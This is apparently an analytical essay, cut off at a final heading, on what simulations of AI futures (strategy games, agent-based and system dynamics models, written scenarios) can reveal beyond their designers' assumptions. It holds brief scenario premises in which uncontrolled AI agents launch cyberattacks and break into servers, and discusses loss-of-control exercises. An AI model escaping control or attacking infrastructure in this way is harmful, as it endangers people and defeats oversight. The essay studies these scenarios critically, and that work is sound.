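# What simulations of AI futures can show beyond their designers' assumptions

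## Four kinds of simulation and the charge of circularity

A simulation of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is a game, model or exercise that generates possible courses of events from stated starting conditions and rules. Researchers build such simulations to study events that have no close precedent and allow no trial run, such as a race between companies to build machines more capable than people. A simulation's mechanics are the rules or equations that turn one state of the simulated world into the next. Whoever writes the mechanics has opinions about how AI will develop, and critics suspect that the results only repeat those opinions. Critics of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study of the world economy, called this "Malthus in, Malthus out". How fair the suspicion is depends on the kind of simulation and on what the critic is objecting to.

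### The four kinds

In a strategy game, teams of people play governments or companies and choose their actions, and a referee (called a facilitator, umpire or adjudicator in some games) decides what happens next. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about competition between states and AI companies, is one example. It grew out of a survey of methods, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), in which Avin warned that role-play depends strongly on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill.

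The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, runs a lighter version with a single team. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants act as the US president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack through vehicles, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did. The researchers supply the crisis, and the players bring judgement from their own careers. The mechanics are minimal, with a facilitator leading the discussion through two turns that the researchers wrote beforehand. The output is the notetakers' record, which analysts condense into the issues that divided the players and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. In a game with a more active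 referee, the referee's rulings are part of the mechanics, and the course of events is also an output.

An agent-based model replaces human players with computer programs. *Agent-Based Modelling* (Shoukat and Moghadas, 2020) lists three components: a set of agents, an environment that determines who can meet whom, and rules for how they interact. A program applies the rules repeatedly. *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes* (Srbljinović and Škunca, 2003) stresses that the collective result is often hard to foresee even when the rules for each agent are very simple. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the agents are AI developers who compete with their neighbours on a network and decide how much safety to observe. The designers supply the rewards, the network and the rules of behaviour, and the model produces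 a pattern of safe and unsafe conduct. Compared with a population in which everybody competes with everybody, networks in which some developers had many more connections than others reduced both the tension between speed and safety and the need for regulation.

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which are the rates at which stocks fill and drain. It does not represent individuals. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a June 2026 post by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, uses such a model to study regulation. In it, AI capability accelerates its own growth. It also causes harms, which lead to public grievance and then to regulation that slows capability, while lobbying hinders this process. Every quantity ranges from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual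 task that a person can. The designers supply the feedback loops and default numbers, users can change some of the numbers, and the output is a graph of each quantity over time.

The fourth kind is the written scenario, whose output is a dated story. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, appeared in April 2025. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes it as a 71-page document that extrapolates current trends. The writers of a scenario supply nearly everything in it. They choose the trends and the actors, and mostly use their own judgement to decide what each event would lead to, so nobody else can rerun the scenario and compare results. In practice the kinds mix. A game needs a written scenario to start from, and a scenario may take its dates from a numerical model.

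### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose that the capability of AI systems doubles every six months, and that some event of interest, the automation of a profession perhaps, happens when capability reaches 64 times today's level. Six doublings take 1 to 64, so the answer is three years. In general:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ today's level)

The six-month doubling time and the threshold of 64 are parameters, numbers in the mechanics that the designer sets or estimates. The doubling time affects the answer more. If the true threshold is 128, the answer changes from three years to three and a half, but if the true doubling time is twelve months, it changes to six.

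A structural assumption is a choice about which things exist in the simulation and what form their relations take. This model contains several. Capability is a single quantity that doubles at a constant pace, and the event depends on nothing else. The model includes no regulators and no chip shortages.

Calibration means setting parameters so that the simulation reproduces known data. If tests a year ago put capability at a quarter of today's level, it has doubled twice in twelve months, so the calibrated doubling time is six months. But a straight line fits the same two measurements just as well. It climbs by three quarters of today's level each year and reaches the threshold in 84 years. Calibration set the parameter for each curve but didn't show which curve was right. A third measurement, from six months ago, would help distinguish them, since capability at that date would be half of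 today's level on the doubling curve and five eighths on the straight line. Shoukat and Moghadas say more generally that matching data in this way is a weak test, because many sets of parameter values may generate the same outputs.

There may be no data to calibrate the threshold against. A program needs exact values, which most social theories don't provide. Srbljinović and Škunca say modellers fill the gap with "stipulative patches", openly stated assumptions that rest more on common sense than on theory. The 64 is surely one of these. No theory implies that a profession disappears at 64 times today's capability rather than at 30 or 1,000 times, which would give about two and a half years and five years respectively.

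Verification is checking that the program or the rules do what the designer intended. If a programmer starts the count at 2 by mistake, the model returns a wrong answer of two and a half years without showing an error message. Shoukat and Moghadas, who include this check in "program validation", recommend testing each part separately and trying extreme values. In this model, a threshold equal to today's level should give a waiting time of zero, and the faulty program would fail that test. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models that play companies in an AI race, verified the game engine before interpreting any of the models' choices.

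Validation checks whether the simulation matches the world well enough for its purpose. A fully verified program may still be useless if the tests of capability measure the wrong thing, or if employers keep hiring people long after machines could do the work. The model might be good enough to show how much a forecast date depends on the doubling time, but unfit for advising a school-leaver on which profession to enter.

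### Three complaints under one name

People who call a simulation circular may mean only that every output follows from the inputs, which is true but not a flaw. Shoukat and Moghadas report a way of reading each run of an agent-based model as a small theorem. If model A produces result R, the run has established "if A then R". This holds even when the model uses random numbers, since the computer generates them from a starting value, which is another input. In a game, the inputs include the players' choices and the referee's rulings, which the designer did not write, but the outputs still follow from the inputs. An output that did not would be a bug, and the same complaint would count against every calculation an engineer makes. "Three years, if capability keeps doubling every six months" is a conditional projection, a statement of what would follow if certain inputs took certain values,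 with no claim that they will.

Circularity in the strict sense means presenting as a finding something the designer had already assumed. One way to do this is to announce a result that restates a single input. With the threshold fixed at 64, the small model's answer is always six times the doubling time, so someone who doubts the assumed doubling time of six months has no reason to believe the answer of three years. A press release that said "simulation shows profession automated within three years" would only restate the designer's opinion of the doubling time.

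Larger models can hide the same thing. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* includes a miniature model in which a growing capacity meets a limiter, such as regulation, that responds to the gap between them. One ratio decides what happens. The following equations, with C for capacity and L for the limiter, behave in the way the post describes:

dC/dt = a(C − L)  and  dL/dt = b(C − L)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap C − L changes at a rate of (a − b) times its own size. If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If b is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off. Starting values affect only the timing and the levels reached. If a user sets b/a to 0.8, sees capacity grow exponentially and reports that regulation cannot contain AI, that result follows from the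 choice of 0.8. The post avoids this problem by stating the condition on the ratio, which anyone can check by algebra, and leaving the value open.

Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* is more open to the charge of circularity. Its main finding is that the spread of DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese AI model, may raise American unemployment to 6.5% without intervention. The study starts from the hypothesis that automation displaces low-skilled workers and that retraining and taxation may offset the damage, so the direction of the result and the usefulness of intervening were assumed before the first run. The 6.5% figure did come from the simulation, but it is only as credible as the parameters behind it.

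The other way to commit the fault is to adjust the simulation until it gives the expected answer. Suppose the designer of the small model had expected about five years, disliked the result of three, and changed the doubling time to ten months. The program now returns five years, and "if A then R" still holds, but the designer can no longer cite the result as support for the expectation. Calibration also adjusts parameters until the output matches a target, but the target is a set of measurements, which can differ from what the designer expected.

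It is not always easy to tell whether a simulation is circular. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* states openly that the modelers' sense of plausible outcomes constrains the model, and that an implausible outcome is a reason to reconsider the logic behind it. This can be useful, because an absurd output is often the first sign of a mistake, and theirs sent the modelers back to the research literature. The paper also treats the causal diagram as its main product and the graphs mostly as a check on consistency. The practice seems harmless when the graphs are used that way, but they cannot afterwards serve as evidence for the intuitions that shaped them.

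Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, faced the same temptation and handled it differently. They discuss GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI. Its documentation describes a loop in which investment pays for computation, and computation yields more capable AI systems that automate more work. On its default settings, GATE gave economic growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The modellers wrote three additions to lower the result: developers who cannot capture all the benefits of their research, investors unsure how much automation is attainable, and workers who cannot move between tasks. But they left all three off by default, reasoning that the more they tamed the model, the more they might be "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome". Even with all three on, growth still passed 30% a year at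 around the point of full automation. Publishing a default that one disbelieves is a little awkward, but it lets readers see what the original mechanics produce and how much the additions change the result.

### When officials are the audience

RAND states on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. Some authors want governments to go further. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends using simulation to test regulatory ideas before they are enacted, and argues that its value lies in revealing unintended consequences, "not in prediction". *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) sketches a "policy simulation laboratory" in which simulated firms respond to proposed rules. However, such a laboratory tests a rule against the designer's beliefs about firms rather than against actual firms.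 If the designer assumed that evasion costs firms little, the simulation will show evasion as an unintended consequence.

An official who sees only the headline result cannot tell which assumption to dispute, and changing one assumption can move a forecast by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), a revision of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less. Critics of system dynamics have long objected that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look certain. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* replies that precision had the opposite effect on the modelers, who found more unknowns the more they had to specify. That is believable for people who built a model, but people who are shown only the finished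 graph have not had that experience.

Exercises raise the problem in another form. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian policy institute, draws on a day-long exercise that the institute hosted in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The report calls its findings preliminary and recommends that governments act immediately, on the grounds that the worst scenarios are increasingly plausible and may be close. A day of discussion is weak evidence for either claim, though both may well be right, because experts bring such judgements with them to an exercise. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the loss of control over AI because the potential harm is so large, so four runs in which AI agents escape give no information about how likely an escape is.

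*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in a crisis over a government-backed AI model that criminals were exploiting. In the scenario, the ministers had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to disclose. The priorities that emerged included independent capacity to evaluate AI and better flows of information from developers. These are sensible, but they come close to restating the scenario's premises as requests. The recommendation that governments agree in advance on thresholds for a national crisis has a better claim to be a finding, because part of the evidence for it was the players' own conduct. They had spent time debating whether they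 faced a national crisis at all. The designers had grounded the exercise in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, so an official who read that report and then attended the session might think that two sources agreed about the state of AI evaluation, when the exercise's account was based on the report.

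## How a simulation can tell its maker something new

Every output of a simulation follows from its inputs, and the designer chose most of them, so what could the designer learn by running it? In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) thought that simulations could produce new knowledge, even though he agreed with sceptics that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it and that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it to do. He gave two reasons.

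One reason a simulation can tell its maker something new is that people do not see everything that follows from what they believe. Correct reasoning adds nothing to its premises, but, as Simon writes, "only God can make direct use of that fact". Meteorologists know the equations for a small parcel of air, but they still need a computer to find out how a very large number of parcels will interact. Simon also recalls the first time-sharing computers, which served many users at once. Their designers understood the parts well, yet most of the designs had serious faults at first, and most predictions of their performance were badly wrong.

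Some simulations don't provide even this kind of new information. The economist A. W. Phillips built the Moniac, a hydraulic machine that imitated a national economy. Simon thought it was a good teaching aid, but that economists could learn nothing from it that they couldn't get from a few simple equations. The doubling-time model in the previous section has the same limitation, since anyone can calculate its answer of three years with a logarithm, without running a program.

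Simon's other reason is that a simulation can be informative even about a system nobody understands well, because the modeller needs only the properties that matter to the question. An engineer may need to know how strong a beam is but not whether it is wood or iron, and chemists knew a great deal about the behaviour of matter before they knew about molecules. If a system's behaviour depends mainly on how its parts fit together, a rough description of the parts is enough to model it.

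Modellers of AI futures have to rely on this second reason, because nobody has equations for a company or a ministry comparable to the equations for air. It gives them less support than it gave the chemists. In Simon's examples, scientists had already confirmed that the omitted details were unimportant. Someone who models a government as a single flow from public grievance to regulation is assuming that the details of government are unimportant too, and running the model cannot test that assumption.

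In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock describes the difference as one of theoretical security. A program that works out whether a rug will fit in a room rests on geometry that nobody disputes, so it hardly seems to be a model. A program that works out whether the rug will look good there has no agreed theory behind it. Climate models have some security because they draw on the physics of fluids. Bullock thinks insecure models can help test whether a theory is consistent and find experiments that would separate rival theories, but would not expect reliable predictions from them. Simulations of AI futures are surely closer to the program that judges how the rug looks than to the one that checks whether it fits.

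### A run as an argument

The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that a simulation run is an argument. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling on a thread while somebody keeps pushing it. For some settings nobody can solve the equation of its motion with pencil and paper, so a program cuts time into short steps. The premises of the argument are the starting angle, the starting speed and two rules that hold at every step:

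new angle = old angle + step length × old speed

new speed = old speed + step length × old acceleration

The forces on the gum determine its acceleration. The conclusion is a list of angles and speeds at later times. Beisbart claims that any run can be rewritten as an argument like this, and that the argument supports the result as strongly as the run did. He also claims that running the program is going through the argument, with the computer as an extension of the scientist's mind. That claim is more contentious, but we can answer Simon's question without it.

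The reconstruction has to be corrected for rounding. A computer that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, for example, may return 10¹⁰. Rounding makes the printed angles differ slightly from those the premises imply, so the conclusion has to be that the gum is *approximately* at the printed angles. Anyone who relies on this conclusion needs a reason to think the errors stay small.

Many simulations start from premises that their makers know to be false. Beisbart considers such a run acceptable if the premises, were they true, would support the conclusion. The result is then a conditional projection. He also denies that people automatically know everything that follows from what they know, so the conclusion of an argument can be new at least in the sense that nobody believed it before.

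Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that this view also holds for simulations that use random numbers. Such a simulation resembles an experiment in that nobody knows the next number until it arrives, but an experiment gets its results from contact with the thing under study. The random numbers may come from a Geiger counter, a roulette wheel or a line of code, and a well-designed simulation gives almost the same answer with each, so its answer cannot be a discovery about any of them.

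A program can estimate π/4, which is about 0.7854, by drawing random numbers r between 0 and 1, working out √(1 − r²) for each, and taking the average. With 100 draws, two runs from different starting values gave 0.816 and 0.773. With 10,000 draws, they gave 0.785 and 0.787. The draws differed, but the formula determined the number that the averages approached. Similarly, when a forecast draws thousands of doubling times at random from a range and reports a spread of dates, that spread is a consequence of the range the designer entered, even though it may look like a collection of observations.

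*Why computer simulations are not inferences* objects that simulations respect the logic of arguments but differ from them in their pragmatics and epistemology. It proposes calling simulations "surrogate experiments", performed knowingly on the wrong kind of system. The comparison with experiments has some merit, since modellers do change a condition, wait, and are surprised by the result. But the paper accepts that simulations respect the logic of arguments, and this is enough to limit what a run can reveal about the world.

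### The limit on information

Information theory states the limit exactly. Let W be the feature of the world in question, A the designer's assumptions (the mechanics, the parameters and the starting conditions) and O the output. The mutual information I(W;O) is the number of bits by which learning O reduces, on average, one's uncertainty about W. If the program computes O from A alone, then

I(W;O) ≤ I(W;A)

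This is the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has A can compute O, so A and O together carry exactly as much information about W as A does alone, and O alone cannot carry more than A and O together.

Suppose the true doubling time of AI capability is either six months or twelve, with equal probability, so learning which is correct provides one bit of information. If the designer's estimate is right three times out of four, whichever value is true, it provides about 0.19 bits. A simulation that starts from this estimate can't provide more than 0.19 bits about the doubling time, even if it has a million lines of code.

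Now let the program also take in something from outside, E. The limit becomes

I(W;O) ≤ I(W;A) + I(W;E|A)

where the last term is what E adds for somebody who already has A. If E is a measurement that is also right three times out of four, and its errors are independent of the designer's, the limit rises from 0.19 to about 0.33 bits. If E is a stream of random numbers, the last term is zero and the limit stays where it was.

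Bullock discusses a proposal that shows how easy this is to forget. The complexity scientist John Casti suggested finding out whether a Super Bowl result was a fluke by having a video game play the match many times. A thousand replays would give a precise percentage, but they would contain only the information about the two teams that the game's makers put in. If the makers overrated one quarterback, every replay would repeat the mistake.

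The inequality leaves three ways to learn from a simulation. One is to discover what its assumptions imply. The inequality describes an ideal reasoner who sees all the consequences of A at once and would learn nothing from running the program. Real designers see few of those consequences, so they can learn from O even though it was implicit in A. What they learn this way is exactly as reliable as the assumptions.

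Designers can also learn something new from outside input. The players in a strategy game may know things about governments that the designer doesn't, and the course of the game can then reflect that knowledge. But players who only repeat the scenario's premises add nothing, and a player with mistaken ideas about how ministers behave may make the output worse.

The last source of new information is comparison with events. The events supply the information, and the simulation makes it usable by showing what the assumptions imply about them. In the previous section's example, a third measurement would separate the doubling curve from the straight line, but it would mean little to someone who hadn't worked out what each curve implied for that date. The comparison can also provide evidence against the assumptions, which running the program alone can do only if they contradict each other.

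### Schelling's model in twelve houses

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example of an unseen consequence in 1971. He asked whether a neighbourhood could become segregated even if none of its residents wanted that, and he explored the question by moving coins around a board. A much smaller version, which can be checked by hand, has six red and six blue households in a ring of twelve houses. Each household is content if at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, are its own colour. If two discontented households of different colours would both be content in each other's houses, they trade. When several trades are possible, the program picks one at random.

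At first the colours alternate. Each household has the other colour next door and its own colour two doors away, so two of its four nearest neighbours share its colour. Every household is content, so nobody moves. Then the households in houses 6 and 7 swap homes for some private reason.

| Stage | Houses 1 to 12 | Discontented | Average share of like neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R B R B R B R B R B R B | none | 50% |
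| 6 and 7 exchange homes | R B R B R R B B R B R B | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 42% |
| 4 and 9 trade | R B R R R R B B B B R B | 2, 11 | 58% |
| 2 and 11 trade | R R R R R R B B B B B B | none | 75% |

Two trades have separated the colours completely, although every household would have been content with half its neighbours sharing its colour. After the exchange, either discontented blue household (4 or 7) could have traded with either discontented red one (6 or 9). A trade between 6 and 7 restores the alternating ring. Each of the other three trades leads to complete separation, because only one trade is available at each later step. So a single exchange of neighbours has a three-in-four chance of permanently breaking up the mixed ring.

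The separated ring is much more stable. If a red and a blue household swap homes across one of its borders, only those two become discontented, and the only swap available to them returns them to their original homes. The rule contains no preference for separation, and both rings satisfy it. It would be hard to tell from the rule alone that the separated ring recovers every time while the other ring recovers only one time in four.

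This difference is easy to explain once the run has shown it. In the alternating ring every household has exactly the two like neighbours it requires, so a small disturbance leaves several households short, whereas eight of the twelve in the separated ring have three or four. The result also depends on how many like neighbours each household requires. If it were only one, every household would still have enough after the exchange between 6 and 7, and the ring would stay mixed.

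The simulation is a counterexample to the inference that the residents of a segregated city must have wanted to live apart. One counterexample is enough to refute it, even though the simulation provides no information about any actual city.

### Sufficient causes and actual causes

The simulation does not establish that mild preferences explain why a particular city is segregated. Joshua Epstein, one of the main advocates of agent-based models in social science, argued that a model has to produce a pattern from the behaviour of individuals before it can explain the pattern. But he added that producing the pattern shows only that the model's rules are sufficient to do so. Other rules may be sufficient too. If a town council ordered the red households into houses 1 to 6 and the blue ones into houses 7 to 12, the ring would end up as in the last row of the table. In real cities, landlords, lenders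 and the law have all kept groups apart.

Modellers call this equifinality, meaning that different mechanics fit the same data equally well. To find the actual cause, one needs evidence that would look different under each candidate explanation. Here the history of the ring would be enough, since the council's order would move everyone at once and the trades would happen in pairs. Modellers can also fit the competing rules to real data. Robustness analysis, which replaces the model with others built on different assumptions, can show how many sets of rules lead to the same pattern, but not which of them was at work. Similarly, a model in which rivalry alone makes AI developers cut corners on safety shows that rivalry could be enough. If actual developers cut corners, they may do so because their investors are impatient or because they think the risk is small, and those causes call for different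 remedies.

Another difficulty is that a modeller may produce a pattern without understanding how it arose. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, compare simulations with the thought experiments of philosophers and physicists. In both, the consequences follow from the premises, but in a simulation, unlike an ordinary thought experiment, one often cannot see why. They therefore argue that after a successful run, the modeller should experiment on the program to develop a theory of why it behaves as it does, and only then relate that theory to the world.

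Bullock explains why this step is easy to skip. Someone who solves equations by hand usually comes to understand the model while building it. A programmer can have a working simulation long before understanding it, because the machine does the intermediate steps. The equations may give a condition such as a < b, while the simulation gives data points, and somebody still has to work out the condition from them. Someone who ran the previous section's miniature model of capacity and regulation at a few settings, without doing the algebra, might well attribute the differences between the graphs to the starting values.

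Philosophers disagree about whether simulation raises philosophical problems of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* cites Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss (2009) for the view that little about what simulations are or how scientists use them is philosophically new. On this view, the hard questions, such as how a simplified model can represent the world, are old questions about models in general. But Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich conclude in a review of the literature that simulations are new scientific tools.

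Frigg and Reiss appear to be right about information. The data processing inequality applies to a page of algebra as well as to a program, and Epstein's warning applies to any model that reproduces a pattern. The best reply is that people who use the result can check a page of algebra line by line, but can't check a run of a billion steps that way. In a later paper on this opacity, Beisbart notes that philosophers consider it relevant to how far one should trust simulation.

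Beisbart and Norton answer that something can be an argument even if no human can follow it. They point to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, in which a computer solved about 100,000 separate problems. Their answer seems correct, but twelve referees spent four years on the proof and still could not vouch for all of it. The referees had no reason to doubt the axioms, though. A minister who receives a graph from a simulation of AI development has to trust both the steps and the premises, and the premises are much less reliable than the steps.

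## Strategy games: what comes from the rules, the referee and the players

Players of a strategy game can bring in knowledge that its designer lacks, but the record of a finished game doesn't show which events came from the rules, which from the referee's rulings and which from the players' beliefs. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about competition between states and AI companies, is a good case for trying to separate these sources because its designers have published a description of its rules and an account of running it for four years.

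### How Intelligence Rising works

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe the version of a strategy game that they ran from 2020 onwards. The game began in 2017 as a role-play exercise with no fixed structure and got written rules in 2019. There are usually four teams, which play the United States, China and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

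Each turn represents two years. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without seeing the other teams' choices. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as a treaty, a blockade or a recruitment drive. The limit of two forces them to prioritize. Research effort moves a team up a technology tree, a fixed chart of which AI capabilities depend on which others. The fourth and highest level contains "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

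Each team has a budget and ratings for soft power, hard power and cyber power. The referee uses these ratings, dice and a good deal of personal judgement to decide what each policy action achieves. Teams can ask for secret actions, which the referee resolves privately. New uses of AI create "concerns", such as misinformation, which lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10. Each team has victory conditions, and some outcomes count as a loss for everybody. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

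Between September 2020 and July 2024, three of the designers refereed 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours. Each referee wrote down what they had learned, and the three then sorted their notes into groups in a session led by a fourth author, who had not refereed. They had report forms for 17 of the games to refresh their memories, but the study doesn't count events in the games. Its claims that something happened "in most games" therefore rest on the memories of three people who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They acknowledge this, and add that their memories are not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons.

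The players were also unusual. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic. It probably also made the games more alike, since many players would have arrived with the same ideas about how an AI race unfolds.

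### Findings that start in the rules

The study includes a table that lists most of its recurring patterns beside the game mechanics they involve, which makes it much easier to trace where each pattern came from. For example, teams put a lot of effort into acquiring AI researchers, data and chips. The rules combine all three into one number, which determines how fast a team can climb the technology tree, so a team that ignored these resources would have been playing badly. The teams' pursuit of them therefore tells us little about how real actors would behave.

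Races between companies follow nearly as directly from the rules. The designers say the game deals with race-like conditions, and they report that a race almost always developed between the companies when research was public. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) listed this among the developers' findings, along with the finding that companies stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The second finding owes more to the players, because no rule required companies to behave this way, although the rules on secret actions made it easy.

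The study also warns that governments will always be catching up with the last generation of AI unless they slow progress down or invest in foresight. But the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create concerns unless governments acted first, and the rules give a government only four policy actions per presidential term. The players also contributed to this result, because government teams kept reacting to the latest problem even after seeing several new ones arrive, though the rules allowed them to act earlier. We can't tell how much of this was short-sightedness and how much was a shortage of actions, because every team faced the same limit.

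### Findings that start with the referee

According to the study, China can nationalise its AI companies outright while Western states cannot, and this often works to China's advantage. But when an American team tried to nationalise a company, the referee made it pass an extra check, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. The difference between the two countries therefore came at least partly from the referees' own view of American politics, which may well be correct. The study recommends that governments explore nationalisation early and adds that it will be harder in the United States, which the referees had already assumed.

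War gamers have long worried about the referee's influence. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of war games, argues that the referee is the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees. In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein (2026) measured how far rulings can vary, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. In these games, a player states the odds that an action will succeed, the referee turns the odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and the dice rolls fixed and changed only the method of ruling.

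The referees in this test were language models, which ruled on the same actions twice. When a model could only adjust a target taken from the rulebook, 3 to 6% of the outcomes changed between rulings. When it chose the target alone, 14 to 16% changed. Even small percentages matter because the events in a game build on each other. Suppose a story depends on ten rulings, and each has an independent 15% chance of being reversed when repeated. All ten would stay the same only about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). At 5% per ruling, they would all stay the same about six times in ten.

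Summary figures can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. One of the four findings that the exercise's designers had published depended on just 15 rulings, and the frequency of that finding changed every time Epstein had a model repeat its rulings.

Human referees may be more or less consistent than these models, but repeating the rulings detects only inconsistency. A referee who always makes nationalisation difficult for Americans would pass the test. Intelligence Rising falls between Epstein's two methods because the referee has numbers to work with but interprets them freely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that their referees differed in how they handled nationalisation and in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. Either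 decision could determine the outcome of a game.

### Findings that start with the players

In the games, the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team. The referees had introduced them as separate and had not told them to cooperate, but their players spent most of their turns at the same table. American companies also tended to side with their government, though less reliably and often in return for favours.

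The choice of roles may explain some of this, because nationality is the obvious way to pair up when a game has two countries and a company from each. To that extent, the blocs teach us something about games with four teams. But the players may also have believed that Chinese companies do what Beijing wants, and acted accordingly. Blocs that formed for that reason are evidence of what the players thought about China, and are evidence about China itself only if the players were well informed. Most of the players came from the United States and Europe. The referees noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and doubted whether a confident portrayal was necessarily accurate.

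This matters most for a change in the referees' own opinions. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and when China won, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. The referees write that over the years they became more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. There may be good arguments for that position, but people who care about AI safety are likely to make any government they play care about it too, and watching them do so dozens of times provides no new information about the real Chinese government.

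Players sometimes improved the mechanics. Chips became a source of conflict in most games, and one participant asked for a separate way to represent computing resources, which the designers then added. In around a third of the most recent games, chips were the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which included seizing its chip factories. Reading that share as a probability would be a mistake, because the players had read the same news about Taiwan as everybody else. The participant's request is a better example of outside knowledge, because it covered something the designers had left out.

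### Why no team delayed

At the last step of the game, no team in the study chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the referee explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Many players worried about AI risk outside the game, so the result doesn't simply reflect what they wanted to happen. Players sometimes agreed to pause development earlier, and those games often ended well, though the referees thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

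The study's table links the companies' late neglect of safety to the victory conditions, and a little arithmetic shows how strong that influence could be. Suppose a team values victory at 1, going without victory at 0 and a catastrophe at −L, and believes its system is safe with probability p. Deploying is better than waiting if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good (L = 99) needs the system to be at least 99% likely to be safe before deploying it. In a game, a catastrophe only disappoints the players. If they dislike that as much as they enjoy winning, L is 1 and any chance of safety above 50% is enough. A player who cares only about winning will deploy at any chance above zero.

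The end of the game adds to the pressure. Teams often reached the top of the technology tree on the final turn, when waiting meant giving up victory. A real company that waits six months can still deploy afterwards. More than one team often got there on that turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending for all of them. If two systems each have an independent 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 49% when both teams deploy. It rises to 70% if one team holds back, but that team then loses to its rival.

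Players may also have deployed because they thought real companies would. People worried about AI risk often expect companies to be reckless, and here they were playing the companies. We can't separate this effect from those of the victory conditions, the final turn and the rivalry between teams, because all of them were present in the same games. Of those three, only the rivalry clearly has a counterpart among real companies. I treat the result as a reason to study how companies behave just before a deployment, and as weak evidence that they won't delay.

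### A speed chosen for teaching

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their median estimates. They wanted to show players that progress might be faster than the players had expected, and a short timescale also kept the geopolitical situation familiar. They did not intend to persuade anyone that the game's pace was accurate. By 2024 they had concluded, to their chagrin, that this pace had been more accurate than their estimates.

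The game's pace can be compared with real events, which is not possible for most games. The designers set it before those events happened, so it could have turned out wrong. But it was only one parameter, and the designers themselves judged whether it matched. The accuracy was also partly luck, because they had chosen the pace for its effect on players. If anything, the episode counts against their forecasting, since their sincere estimates were less accurate than a figure they had deliberately exaggerated.

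It gives some support to findings that depend on the pace of progress, but none to the referees' rulings on nationalisation, the safety rolls or the players' portrayal of China. Governments in the game fell behind partly because the technology moved so fast, and that premise now looks more plausible than it did in 2020. One of the game's structural assumptions did badly over the same four years. The designers built the story around giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, with start-ups appearing only as occasional shocks, and they concede that small start-ups went on to lead the development of the most innovative AI.

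### The AI 2027 exercise and its loop

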